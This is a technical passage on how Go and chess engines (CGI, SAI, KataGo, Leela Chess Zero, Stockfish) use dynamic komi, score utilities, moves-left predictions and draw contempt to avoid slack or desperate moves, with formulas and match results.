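Wu and colleagues at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan instead gave a single network 41 outputs, which estimate Black's winrate at each komi from -12.5 to 27.5. To train them, the team played every self-play game until each point on the board had an owner. Each game then provided 41 labels. If Black finished 7 points ahead before komi, for example, they labeled the game a win for Black at every komi up to 6.5 and a loss from 7.5 upward. They also trained the network to predict who would own each point.

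For one position, the network gave Black a winrate of 60% at a komi of 2.5, 51% at 3.5, 51% at 4.5 and 42% at 5.5. The winrate is the same at 3.5 and 4.5 because the difference between the players' areas is odd when all 361 points have an owner. Only 1.5% of the self-play games ended with an even difference, so most one-point changes of komi change the winner of either many games or almost none.

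The komi where the winrate crosses 50% also gives an estimate of the margin. In human games that ended in counting, this estimate was within 3 points of the real result about 20% of the time at the start of a game and 75% near the end.

The extra labels made the engine stronger even without dynamic komi. In 500 games at one second per move, the version with 41 outputs beat an otherwise similar program with a single-output network 60.4% of the time. Predicting ownership as well raised this to 67.6%. The search still maximizes the winrate at the true komi, so these gains probably come from the extra information in each game, since the network learns by how much a player won.

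A program that has a winrate for every komi doesn't have to adjust the komi one point at a time. Wu and colleagues' method finds the nearest komi that gives a winrate between 45% and 55%, then moves the komi part of the way there. It moves about 97% of the way at the start of the game, 80% at move 100 and 13% at move 250, so the search returns to the true komi as the result becomes clearer.

The team tested it with their program CGI, which played White and gave one to four stones to an earlier version of itself. The table shows CGI's winrate over 250 games per entry. All four versions used the new network.

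| Stones given | No dynamic komi | One point at a time | Average rollout score | Nearest komi from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |

Over the four handicaps, the network-based method won 49.3% of its games and the version without dynamic komi won 41.3%, a gap too large to be chance. In even games the win rates were 83.2% and 80.8%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

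Adjusting the komi one point at a time, Pachi's best method, did not help CGI. Wu and colleagues say that one-point steps are too small to keep up with a value network's winrate, which reacts strongly to komi. The rollout-score method, which had failed in Pachi's even games, did almost as well in CGI as the team's own method (48.5% over the four handicaps).

When they repeated the test with a single-output network, so that only the rollouts could use the changed komi, the two best methods won just 42 to 43% of games over the same handicaps. Almost all of the benefit disappeared, which supports the view that the network's fixed komi was the obstacle.

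### A curve with two parameters

SAI, the engine that Morandin and colleagues built from Leela Zero, replaces the 41 outputs with two numbers for each position. They are the lead and the steepness b of the sigmoid:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b · (lead + x)))

Here x is the number of bonus points given to the player to move, on top of the real komi. P(0) is the ordinary winrate, and P(-10) is the chance of winning by more than 10 points.

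One game result cannot determine both the lead and b. A winrate of 73% could mean a lead of 2 points with b = 0.5 or a lead of 1 point with b = 1. Only a change in komi distinguishes the two. If the player gives up 2 points, the winrate falls to 50% in the first case and 27% in the second. The network therefore needs to be trained on games from similar positions at different komi.

Morandin and colleagues did not think that scoring a single game at many komi values would solve this. They mainly objected that the method would be right only if the self-play engine learned to play perfectly for points. If a player who could have won by 25 points gives some away and wins by 10, the game goes into the training data as a loss at every komi between those margins. They also argued that such data cannot determine b. This second argument is less convincing, since a network sees many similar positions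 with different final margins, and Wu and colleagues' winrates change gradually with komi.

SAI's training produces games at different komi by branching:

1. The program plays a full game against itself from the empty board, at a komi drawn at random from around the value that its network currently rates as fair.
2. Each position in that game has a small chance, 2% in the 9 × 9 experiments, of becoming the start of a new game.
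3. The program sets the komi of the new game to cancel the lead that the network estimates in that position, so that the players start about even.
4. It plays the new game to the end and adds the result to the training data, with the new komi.

A game can therefore still be close when Black is 20 points ahead, because Black now has to win by more than 20, and slack moves lose such games. On a 7 × 7 board, the team could not estimate both parameters accurately without branching.

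They then trained SAI on 9 × 9 boards in two runs, using two PCs with entry-level graphics cards. The longer run took about 1.5 million games. Both runs gave a fair komi of 7 points, although their networks tended to open with different moves.

SAI's match against Oh Chimin, the strong amateur from the earlier section, shows how an engine benefits from knowing the komi. SAI won the third game as White with a komi of only 3.5. Oh estimated that he would have won it with two more points, so in the fourth game, at a komi of 1.5, he repeated his moves up to move 15. SAI answered with B4 instead of the D2 it had played in the third game. A single-komi network would have evaluated the two positions identically. Oh won the fourth game, but SAI won the fifth as Black at a komi of 13.5.

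### SAI's two settings, lambda and mu

Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, control how far SAI shifts its threshold. The setting μ can't be larger than λ. Let p be SAI's ordinary winrate in the current position. Each setting defines a target between p and 50%:

target(λ) = λ · 0.5 + (1 - λ) · p

target(μ) = μ · 0.5 + (1 - μ) · p

SAI reads off its curve how many bonus points x(λ) and x(μ) would bring the winrate to these targets. If it is ahead, both numbers are negative or zero. It then evaluates every later position r in the search by the average of that position's own curve over this range:

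V(r) = 1 / (x(λ) - x(μ)) · ∫ P_r(x) dx, from x(μ) to x(λ)

If λ and μ are equal, V(r) is the winrate at a single number of bonus points. SAI maximizes its ordinary winrate when both are 0. With both at 1, it always searches as if the position were level, so it tries to gain every point.

The table gives the formula's values for a lead of 20 points with b = 0.5, and for a move that gives away two of those points.

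| λ | μ | Bonus points averaged | Value if SAI keeps the points | Value after the slack move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 0.5 | 0 | -17.8 to 0 | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 0 | -20 to 0 | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | -20 to -17.8 | 63.1% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 1 | -20 | 50.0% | 26.9% |

Even with the mildest setting in the table, λ at 0.5 and μ at 0, losing the two points lowers a move's value by 4 percentage points instead of 0.008. The average still includes the true threshold, so a move that endangers the win also loses value. When μ is above 0, the range leaves out the true threshold, and the search no longer directly accounts for whether the player wins. Stefan had suggested a similar method in 2011, which added up the winrates at several komi levels with more weight on the lower ones.

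SAI sets the range of bonus points at the current position and keeps it for the whole search. If it recalculated the range for each later position, a move that threw away the lead would be penalized less, because the new range would include extra points to make up for the blunder. With both settings at 1, recalculating would give every position a value of 50%.

### Larger margins and fewer wins

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings with three strong 9 × 9 networks, at 1,000 simulations per move and 400 games per pairing. The opponents were the same networks at the ordinary setting and three weaker networks. Even the weakest was better than a strong amateur, though not at professional level.

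Against that weakest network, with SAI as White, setting both λ and μ to 1 raised the average winning margin from 7.5 points to 31.2 but lowered SAI's winrate from 97.2% to 80.8%. The winrate fell much further against opponents of equal strength. As Black, SAI won 30% of those games at the ordinary setting and 0.5% with λ and μ at 1.

Black's collapse resembles the trailing case in the bell-curve example. At a komi of 7.5, half a point above what SAI rates as fair, Black starts slightly behind. An engine that always rates its position as even has no reason to look for the points it needs. Morandin and colleagues expected the inflated estimate to make SAI choose worse moves when it was behind.

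They therefore tried turning on the settings only when SAI's ordinary winrate was above 50% or 70%. The table shows averages for the three strong networks playing White, and the margins are from the games they won.

| λ, μ | Active when | Wins against equals | Margin | Wins against weakest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (ordinary winrate) | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | always | 61.8% | 11.4 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
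| 0.5, 0 | above 50% | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0.5 | always | 50.8% | 16.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1, 0.5 | above 50% | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | above 70% | 60.0% | 17.4 | 89.2% | 31.7 |

The winrate threshold helped Black most. With λ at 1 and μ at 0.5, Black won 0.8% of its games against equal opponents when the settings were always active, 26.8% when they were active only above a 50% winrate, and 28.7% when they were active only above 70%.

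The threshold also increased the margins, probably because SAI plays the undecided part of the game better at its ordinary setting and so has a larger lead to extend later. Against equally strong opponents, SAI won more games with a 70% threshold than with a 50% one, but gained fewer points.

With λ at 0.5, μ at 0 and a 50% threshold, White won by 8.6 more points against opponents of equal strength, but its winrate fell by 5 percentage points. Morandin and colleagues found this drop statistically significant. Against the weakest network, the same setting gained 10.2 points, and winrate rose slightly, possibly by chance.

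An engine can play for extra points against a much weaker opponent with little risk, because the win is seldom in doubt. Between equals, even a 70% winrate leaves a substantial chance of losing, and playing for a bigger margin increases it.

### Recovering a lost game

The same settings can grant SAI points when it is behind. Morandin and colleagues tested this in four kinds of handicap games, with SAI playing White against the weakest network. In the hardest kind, Black started with two stones on the board and the komi was 6.5, a severe handicap on 9 × 9.

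Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games at the ordinary setting. With λ at 0.5, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network, which had done better than the others at the ordinary setting, did not improve noticeably. Raising λ to 1 did not improve results further, and the effect of λ was inconsistent in the three easier handicaps.

These results fit the idea that pretending the game is even helps a much stronger player who is far behind and can wait for mistakes. They don't show that it helps between equal players, where Black's results suggest the opposite. Morandin and colleagues say SAI would probably do better if it went back to its ordinary winrate as soon as an opponent's mistake made the game close again, but they did not test this.

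### Fewer slack moves, from a weaker engine

In the blind comparison, two amateurs found fewer slack moves by SAI, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, than by Leela Zero. SAI's average margin was also larger, and it remained larger (15 points against 6) when Morandin and colleagues counted only the 32 of the 40 games whose scores both amateurs rated as reliable.

However, SAI won 194 of its 200 games as White against the weak opponent, while Leela Zero won all of its games. The sample of 20 came only from SAI's wins, so the amateurs never saw the six games it lost. In a direct match of 400 games, Leela Zero beat SAI at this setting 359 times. Part of that gap must come from the networks, since SAI's was trained separately, and the match does not show how much comes from the setting.

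Morandin and colleagues mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1 during training, because higher values seemed to weaken the engine. They set both to 0 for SAI's matches against Oh and the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo, whom it beat in all three games, because their main aim there was to win. SAI seems to have played slack moves against Hayashi too.

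## KataGo's score utility

KataGo keeps the real komi in its search and adds a small reward for points to the reward for winning. David Wu calls this the score utility. It leads the engine to choose a 20-point win over an 18-point win, but it is small enough that a narrow win is still worth much more than a loss.

### The formula

Let x be the final margin from the engine's point of view, including komi. For a game that ends with margin x, Wu sets the total reward at

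sign(x) + c · f((x - x0) / b), where f(y) = (2/π) · arctan(y)

- sign(x) is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, the same outcome-only reward that AlphaGo had.
- c sets how much points matter. Wu began KataGo's main training run with c at 0.5 and later lowered it to 0.4. An early version of his paper, dated March 2019, describes a run that went down to 0.3.
- x0 is the center of the curve, where the score utility is zero. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x0 to the margin that its network expects from the current position.
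- b is the width of the board, which is 19 for full-size Go.

The function f rises from -1 to +1 in an S shape and is steepest at zero. The score utility therefore lies between -c and +c. With c at 0.4, even the narrowest win is worth more than 0.6 and even the narrowest loss less than -0.6, so every win is worth more than every loss.

### What a point is worth

Suppose c is 0.4 on a 19 × 19 board and a move leads with certainty to a result five points below x0. Its score utility is

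0.4 · (2/π) · arctan(-5/19) = -0.066

The reward for winning runs from -1 to +1, so one percentage point of winrate is worth 0.02. The five points therefore cost KataGo as much as 3.3 percentage points of winrate. For other losses, the same formula gives:

| Points lost for certain | Cost in utility | Same cost in percentage points of winrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 1.3 |
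| 5 | 0.066 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 10.3 |
| 60 | 0.322 | 16.1 |

Suppose KataGo wins 99% of the time if it takes five points. Leaving them can raise its winrate by at most one percentage point, which is less than the 3.3 it would need to give them up, so it takes them. An engine that counted only wins would leave them if its network happened to rate the other move at 99.1%.

But KataGo will also accept a higher risk of losing to keep points. If leaving the five points wins 99% of games, KataGo still takes them as long as doing so wins at least 95.7%, so it may lose up to about four times as often.

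The exchange rate is the same at a 50% winrate, but it seldom changes the choice of move, because five points usually bring much more than 3.3 percentage points of winrate. On the S-shaped winrate curve from the earlier sections, with a steepness of 0.5, falling from level to five points behind lowers a player's winrate by 42 percentage points. In an even game, the score utility matters only when the extra points come with extra risk. KataGo would choose a move with a 47% winrate and five more points for certain over a move with a 50% winrate.

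The same curve shows where the score utility starts to matter more than the reward for winning. The table gives the penalty for a move that loses two points, in percentage points of winrate.

| Lead | Cost from the lower winrate | Cost from the score utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 1.3 |

With the score utility, playing the slack move at a lead of 20 reduces expected utility by about 170 times as much as it did without it. In the earlier example with priors of 0.2 and 0.8, the better move now needs about 2,400 simulations to overtake the slack one at this lead, down from about 72 million.

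A shorter search of 1,600 simulations still plays the slack move, but it gives the better move 44% of the visits instead of 20%. Self-play training then corrects the prior, because the network learns its prior from the visits. The next search of such a position would start with a prior of 0.44 and give the better move 66% of the visits. Under an outcome-only reward, the prior would have stayed at 0.2.

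Wu expected such an effect. He argued that when one side is far ahead, the reward for winning may no longer differ between moves, but the moves that gain the most points would very probably be good in a closer game too.

### From a predicted mean and spread to an expected utility

Most positions at the edge of the search tree are far from the end of the game, so KataGo has to estimate their score utility. Its network predicts the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the final margin. KataGo treats the margin as a normal distribution with those values and averages the curve over it:

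E(score utility) ≈ ∫ c · f((x - x0) / b) · N(x; μ, σ²) dx

where N is the height of the bell curve at x. A precomputed table supplies the result, because calculating the integral for every position would slow the search.

The averaging makes points count for less in an unsettled position, where many of the possible results fall on the flat parts of the curve. If μ is five points below x0 and σ is 20, the loss in utility is about 0.043 (equivalent to 2.1 percentage points of winrate) instead of 0.066. The bell curve fits badly when the result depends on one large group, because the possible scores then fall into two clusters. The error shrinks as the search plays out the fight and evaluates the two outcomes separately.

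### Why the curve flattens, and why its center moves

Wu bounded the score utility so that it rewards simple, likely gains near x0 without giving too much weight to large, unlikely gains or losses. Suppose an engine must choose between the certain half-point win from the earlier section and a gamble that either wins by 60 points or loses by half a point. An engine that maximized its average margin would take the gamble even if it succeeded only one time in 60. With c at 0.4 and x0 at half a point, KataGo takes it only if it succeeds at least 86% of the time.

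That is a large improvement, but KataGo would still take a 14% risk of losing a game it had already won. A smaller c lowers that risk but also reduces the penalty for a slack move, so Wu had to compromise.

KataGo moves the center, x0, so that points still matter when the lead is large. If x0 stayed at zero, a player with a 60-point lead would be on the flat part of the curve, where one more point is worth only 0.06 percentage points of winrate. Moving the center to 60 restores that value to 0.7. The center then stays fixed until the search ends. If it followed the expected margin inside the tree, a position in which KataGo had just lost ten points would still have a score utility of zero. SAI fixes its range of bonus points at the start of each search for the same reason.

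Because the center moves between searches, several small losses reduce the utility more than one large loss. Six losses of 10 points reduce it by 0.74 in total, while a single loss of 60 points reduces it by 0.32. The formula therefore penalizes a leader more for losing points throughout the endgame than for giving up a large area once to make the win safe, which is roughly what a strong player would want.

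### Points when behind

The score utility also discourages threats that lose points. In the earlier example, an engine with a 0.1% chance of winning has a useless threat that lowers that chance by 0.01 percentage points. With an outcome-only reward, the threat kept its apparent advantage for almost 3 million simulations. If the threat also loses two points, the score utility cuts that to roughly 150 simulations.

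However, the same term can make a losing engine give up a real chance of winning. In Wu's forum example, the engine chose a complicated game, which it lost by 20 points on average, over a certain loss by about 4. If the complicated game gives a 5% chance of winning and c is 0.4, the 16 points saved add more utility than that chance does, so KataGo would choose the narrow loss. It would choose the complicated game only if the chance of winning were at least about 8% or 9%.

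Most users would not notice the difference, because engines usually resign at about this point. A programmer who only wants to win the match would set c lower. Wu set c to 0.25 in his test matches against Leela Zero, though he does not say why.

### Predicting the score and pursuing it

KataGo's score utility makes it play for points, and its network also learns to predict the score. An engine can predict the score without playing for points, as CGI did.

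The network estimates who will own each intersection at the end of the game, on a scale from +1 for the player to move to -1 for the opponent. It also gives a probability to every possible final margin. Training applies two penalties to the margin prediction. One depends only on the probability the network gave to the actual margin. The other compares cumulative probabilities, so it is smaller for a prediction two points off than for one 30 points off.

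Wu gives an intuition for why the ownership target helps even a strong network, which must already have learned that the player with more of the board wins. Suppose the network predicts that a group is safe and the opponent captures it. If the only training signal is that the network lost, it may need many such games to learn what went wrong. The ownership target shows which stones it got wrong.

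To measure the benefit of the ownership and score targets, Wu trained KataGo again without them. The full version reached 1329 Elo and the reduced version 1139. By the Elo formula, the full version should win about three in four games between them.

Some of that gap may come from pursuing the score as well as predicting it. The search needs the network's score predictions to calculate a score utility, so when Wu removed those predictions in a similar test in the March 2019 version of the paper, he had to remove the score utility too.

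That version also includes a run that kept all the predictions and removed only the score utility. From this run, Wu concludes that pursuing the score "clearly improves the efficiency of learning". He found evidence that pursuing the score gave the network sharper move preferences to learn from, but its effect on the ownership predictions was less clear. The final version of the paper, from November 2020, does not include this run.

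The networks in these tests were relatively small and reached about the level of a strong amateur. The tests also measured how quickly KataGo learns, not how many games a finished engine loses by playing for points. A direct test would have one network play a long match against itself, with the score utility switched on for one side only. SAI's programmers ran a comparable test of their own settings, and a mild preference for points lowered White's winrate against equal opponents by about five percentage points.

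KataGo became very strong while using the score utility. After about a week of training on a few dozen graphics cards, it won 226 of 500 games against a Leela Zero network of professional strength or better, at 6,400 simulations a move. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fifth of the computing that Leela Zero had used to reach that level. But KataGo differed from Leela Zero in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the score utility alone.

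### Playing decided games to the end

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo never resigns in self-play, because training its network requires the final margin and the final owner of each intersection, and a resigned game has neither.

To save computation, KataGo searches less once a game looks decided. If both players' searches have put the losing side's winrate below 5% for five turns, KataGo runs fewer simulations and gives the position less weight in training. At a winrate of 1%, for example, a search of 600 simulations shrinks to 200, and the position gets 28% of its normal weight. Playing on rather than resigning also avoids the false labels that resignation can cause.

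These extra moves are useful for training only if both sides keep playing for points. An engine rewarded only for the outcome may let its opponent take territory that it could easily have defended. The ownership target would then record those points as the opponent's, and the network would learn that safe territory is uncertain. This was another of Wu's reasons for the score utility, which rewards both players for defending their points after the winner is clear.

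KataGo also trains on many different komi values and on handicap games, and its network receives the komi as an input. It can therefore estimate its winrate at a komi of 7.5 or 20 without the 41 outputs that CGI needed. When a training game begins with an unusual opening move, KataGo estimates how many points the move lost and adjusts the komi so that the rest of the game is close.

### Average score and lead

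The margin in KataGo's score utility is the self-play average that KataGo formerly displayed as the score. This average includes the results of the losing side's gambles, so it exaggerated leads. KataGo's January 2020 release notes, on the page that begins with *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, give the example of a free extra stone for Black. The stone is worth about 14 points, twice the fair komi, but KataGo might report a lead of 20, because in self-play the losing side would lose about 6 more points on average by taking risks to turn the game around.

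Analysis programs now show the lead instead of the average score. The lead is the number of points that would make the game fair, and KataGo's networks have since learned to estimate it. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu explained that the search would keep using the average score because he was nervous that replacing it would break the mathematics of adding the two rewards.

His worry makes sense. The reward for winning and the score utility both depend on how the same game ends, and the average self-play margin is taken over those endings. The lead comes from a different game, in which one player receives extra points. An engine that combined the winrate from the first game with the lead from the second would be adding rewards from games that cannot both happen.

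The 6 points also show that KataGo still gambles when behind, despite the score utility. Some of that gambling must be sound, since a player who is 14 points behind has to complicate the game to win. The average does not show how many of the 6 points went to sound gambles.

### The default settings

KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists the default weights. As of May 2024, the reward for winning has a weight of 1.0, and the score utility has two parts:

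- A static part with a weight of 0.10, whose center stays at zero.
- A dynamic part with a weight of 0.30, whose center follows the expected margin but lies 20% of the way back toward zero. Its curve is also narrower, with a scale of 0.75 times the width of the board.

Near the center of the dynamic part, a point is worth the same as in the paper with c at 0.4, because 0.30 divided by 0.75 is 0.4. But the curve is narrower than the paper's and flattens sooner, so very large gains and losses count for less. The static part adds a little utility for any improvement in the margin, and the effect is largest in close games.

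Because the center is pulled toward zero, it is at 16 when KataGo expects to lead by 20 points. KataGo is then on the upper half of the curve, where losing points lowers the utility more than gaining the same number raises it, so the score utility favors steady play. When KataGo expects to trail by 20 points, the center is at -16 and the curve slightly favors risk. Both effects push the engine in the same direction as the reward for winning.

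Other defaults affect slack and desperate moves more directly:

- KataGo can choose a move with fewer visits than the most-visited one, if it has at least 15% as many and its value is reliably higher. This helps when the prior favors a slack move.
- Above a winrate of 95%, KataGo uses only 40% of its normal search, to play faster against people. This makes slack moves more likely, since it has fewer simulations to tell good endgame moves from slightly worse ones.
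- KataGo discards useless moves that only prolong a lost game.
- KataGo resigns when its winrate has been below 5% for three turns in a row. Users can tell it to play on if the game is close on points.

The rule against useless moves excludes the most pointless desperate moves, which delay a loss but cannot prevent it. A threat that might work if the opponent overlooks it is harder to exclude by a rule.

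### Handicap games

The score utility does not solve the problem of handicap games, where a network trained only on games between equally strong players would give White almost no chance of winning. Wu addressed this by changing the network's assumptions about the opponent, whereas dynamic komi adjusts the score to make the game look closer.

KataGo's January 2020 release introduced a setting called playout doubling advantage (PDA). For training, Wu had the program play games against itself in which one side searched more than the other. The side with more search learned to beat a weaker version of itself, and the other learned to play safely and resist. PDA sets how large a difference in search the network assumes. Each unit is a doubling of the search, so at a PDA of 2 KataGo plays as if it had four times as many simulations as its opponent. Users can set any value from -3 to 3.

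By default, KataGo sets the playout doubling advantage (PDA) from the handicap and komi, assuming that the game is a fair contest between unequal players. It allows up to 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead. If KataGo gives a handicap worth 40 points, the PDA is at most 1.8 doublings, or about 3.5 times the opponent's search. KataGo then plays more aggressively and may overplay a little.

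The reverse setting was added in March 2020. When KataGo receives handicap stones, it now assumes that its opponent is stronger and plays more solidly. According to the release notes, this should greatly improve its results as Black. Members of the Leela Zero chat group tested the change, but the notes give no match figures. The notes also describe the scaling as probably far from optimal and recommend tuning the PDA to a particular opponent for better results.

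With a correct PDA, the engine estimates its chances accurately, whereas changing the komi always makes the score wrong. White's winrate in a four-stone game can be 40% if Black is as much weaker as the PDA assumes. Because that estimate is no longer on the flat end of the curve, the search can distinguish good moves from bad ones without shifting the threshold. But if Black is as strong as White, a high PDA will lead White to overplay against someone who can punish it.

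KataGo does not apply its automatic PDA when analyzing games. A student who studies a handicap game therefore sees winrates for equal players, which can differ from those KataGo would use if it were playing.

### The slack moves that remain

KataGo still gives up points occasionally. According to the January 2020 notes, it may sometimes play an unnecessary defensive move in its own territory when it is far enough ahead and "wants to be safe". Such a move loses a point under Japanese-style rules, which count empty territory but not the stones in it.

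By the paper's formula, one point is worth 0.7 percentage points of winrate, so an extra defensive move that gives up a point is justified if it removes a greater danger than that. An engine with a 99% winrate might therefore be right, by its own estimate, to play the move. But the network may overrate the danger, in which case the move wastes a point.

KataGo also falls short of perfect play in the endgame. In *Analysing KataGo*, researchers at the University of Alberta tested it on endgame puzzles for which a special solver can calculate the best move. In the original 22 puzzles, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a small mistake loses the game. With a strong network and a short search of 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of them.

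The researchers also had KataGo play against the solver from a larger and mostly easier set of positions. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games. These puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames and are much harder than most real endgames, so KataGo should fail less often in ordinary play. Still, a leader with a few points to spare would probably have won despite many of these mistakes, which supports keeping a reserve.

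The study distinguished moves that only preserve the best result from moves that are also locally the largest. On one set of 345 positions, KataGo with a strong network and 100 visits preserved the best result every time but picked a largest move only 74% of the time. The researchers think KataGo concentrates on finding any win. AlphaGo made the same kind of choice at move 264 of its fifth game against Lee Sedol.

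The score utility would not correct such a choice, because both moves lead to the same final margin under perfect play. It also cannot correct a misjudgment of the position. In one of the original puzzles, only a move at K1 wins. KataGo put the winrate of every move below 40%, and after more than 25,000 visits it had devoted nearly all of its search to a losing move at F11. According to the researchers, KataGo had not learned the relative values of certain long, narrow corridors of territory, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

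## Chess engines: won positions, draws and games at odds

KataGo's score utility needs a margin of victory, which chess does not have. Chess engines rewarded only for the result still play slack moves, but they waste time or material instead of points.

### Winning slowly

AlphaZero labels every position in a won game +1, whether checkmate came 3 moves later or 80. A network trained on these labels gives almost any easily won position a value close to 1. The policy prior then determines which winning move the engine plays, as in Go.

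Suppose an engine has two winning moves. One forces mate within a few moves, and the search correctly values it at 1.000, but its prior is 0.1. The other leaves the engine a rook ahead, with a value of 0.998 and a prior of 0.9. With an exploration constant of 1.1, the mating move gets about 83 of the first 800 simulations, so the engine plays the other one. The next position will probably be similar, and this can go on for dozens of moves. A rule that always plays a mate the search has proved would help in this case, but not when the mate is too deep for the search to find.

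Engines can lose material in the same way. If an engine wins 99.9% of its games whether it is ahead by a queen or a rook, its reward gives it no reason to keep the queen. The evaluation is the same whether giving up the queen simplifies the win or achieves nothing.

Delay has a limit, because a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A network that takes this count as an input can learn that a won position loses value as the limit approaches. The engine may therefore shuffle its pieces for 40 moves and then push a pawn. Pawns cannot move backward, so each push uses up a pawn move the engine might have needed later. Waiting too long can also turn a win into a draw, as it sometimes did in Schmidt and colleagues' small chess endgame.

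Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela or Lc0, is the best-known open-source engine of AlphaZero's type. On TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, one member replies in the thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* that winning earlier doesn't matter under the rules. He argues that Leela would learn to mate sooner if a win in 100 moves earned 1 point and a win in 80 moves earned 1.2. He suggests that people who dislike long games stop them and award the win. This works when the evaluation is right, but an engine that prolongs a won game has more chances to reach a position it has misjudged.

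### Predicting the moves left

Leela's programmers added a "moves left head" in version 0.25, released in April 2020. Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, describes it as an extra network output that predicts how many plies (moves by one player) remain in the game.

The search uses the prediction as a tie-breaker. When the evaluation is beyond a set threshold, the search gives a small bonus to moves that should shorten a game Leela is winning or lengthen one it is losing. The bonus is capped, so a much shorter game can't make up for a clearly worse evaluation.

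Suppose the bonus in the example above favors the mating move by 0.03. The mating move would then need about 3,000 simulations to overtake the other move, instead of about 770,000 without the bonus. The bonus works like KataGo's score utility, with game length in place of points. It should have little effect on strength, because it mostly changes how Leela plays games that are already decided. It can save a few wins that would otherwise be drawn under the 50-move rule, and lose a few when the shorter path is riskier than it looks.

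The network learns this prediction from the actual length of games, including any shuffling in them. It therefore estimates how long engines like Leela take to win a position, which can be much longer than the shortest win.

### Engines that count material

Traditional chess engines had a built-in measure of progress. They added up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Such an engine scores a nine-pawn lead higher than a five-pawn lead, even if it would win every game from either position. These engines also score a forced mate as a very large number minus the number of plies it takes, so they choose the fastest mate they have found.

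Stockfish now uses a neural network instead of this count, but its search still compares scores that keep rising as the advantage grows. The score it shows users is no longer a count of pawns. According to lynx-chess' *WDL_model*, an adapted copy of the software that fits Stockfish's win probabilities, a displayed score of +1.00 (100 centipawns) means a 50% chance of winning from that position. This calibration applies to games Stockfish plays against itself, at move 32 and at the longer of its standard test speeds.

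The curve behind this number is S-shaped like SAI's, but its midpoint is at +1.00, because level chess positions are usually drawn:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 - x) / s))

Here x is the displayed score and s sets the width of the curve. With s at 0.25, an invented value, the winning chance is about 2% at 0, 50% at +1, 98% at +2 and 99.97% at +3. Beyond that it hardly changes. An engine that maximized this winning chance would gain little by choosing +9 over +5, but Stockfish still prefers +9 because the calibration changes the displayed score and does not affect the search.

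Endgame tablebases can make even a material-counting engine play strange moves. A tablebase stores the exact result of every position with few pieces, usually up to seven including the kings. When the search reaches one of these positions, the engine uses the stored result instead of its evaluation. An engine with a large advantage may therefore give up a rook to reach a tablebase win, because it scores a certain win higher than any estimate.

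The widely used Syzygy tablebases store the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the 50-move count, but not the distance to mate. An engine that follows this distance always keeps the win but may play oddly. For example, it might force the opponent to capture a spare piece, because the capture resets the count and the remaining pieces can still win. Human players would usually keep the piece and mate sooner.

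### What a draw is worth

AlphaZero counts a draw as 0. Leela has predicted wins, draws and losses separately since version 0.21, in February 2019. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives an example of its output with a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, for a value of 0.395 - 0.281 = 0.114.

Separate probabilities let the programmers change what a draw is worth. If a draw is worth d instead of 0, the value becomes

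W - L + d · D

where W, D and L are the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Compare the example with an invented quieter move that wins 20% of games, draws 72% and loses 8%. At d = 0 the quiet move is slightly better, 0.120 to 0.114. At d = -0.1 the sharper move leads, 0.082 to 0.048. At d = -1 a draw is as bad as a loss, as it is for White in an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which Black wins the match with a draw.

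Leela's programmers introduced this draw score in March 2020 and found it disappointing because it had little effect on the openings Leela chose (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). When almost every sensible move leads to a draw, a lower draw score reduces the value of all these moves by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which one Leela chooses. The programmers also tried training a network only on Armageddon games, but White's chances of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position were too slim.

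### Contempt

Contempt is the older name for treating a draw as worse than 0, because the engine plays as if it should beat its opponent. Leela's version, added in 2023 with release 0.30, adjusts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The user enters a rating for the players and the rating gap between them. A lower rating shifts the probabilities toward wins and losses, to allow for less accurate play, and the gap shifts them in favor of the stronger side.

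Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who commentates on engine games, describes the WDL contempt setting as telling Leela that its opponent is rated, for example, 400 points lower and asking for openings that maximize its chances. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, he says Leela then sharpens its play to suit the gap. The same gap has less effect at higher ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024).

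The adjustment changes the evaluations but not the policy prior, which still proposes moves that suit a game between equals. This is a weakness in odds games. It is also why the Leela Chess Zero project recommends at least 10,000 simulations per move when contempt is on. With extreme contempt settings, the project also recommends raising the threshold for the moves-left bonus to 0.9 or 0.95, probably because contempt can make an unclear position look won, and the bonus would then push Leela to finish a game it has not yet won.

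### A piece down against a perfect opponent

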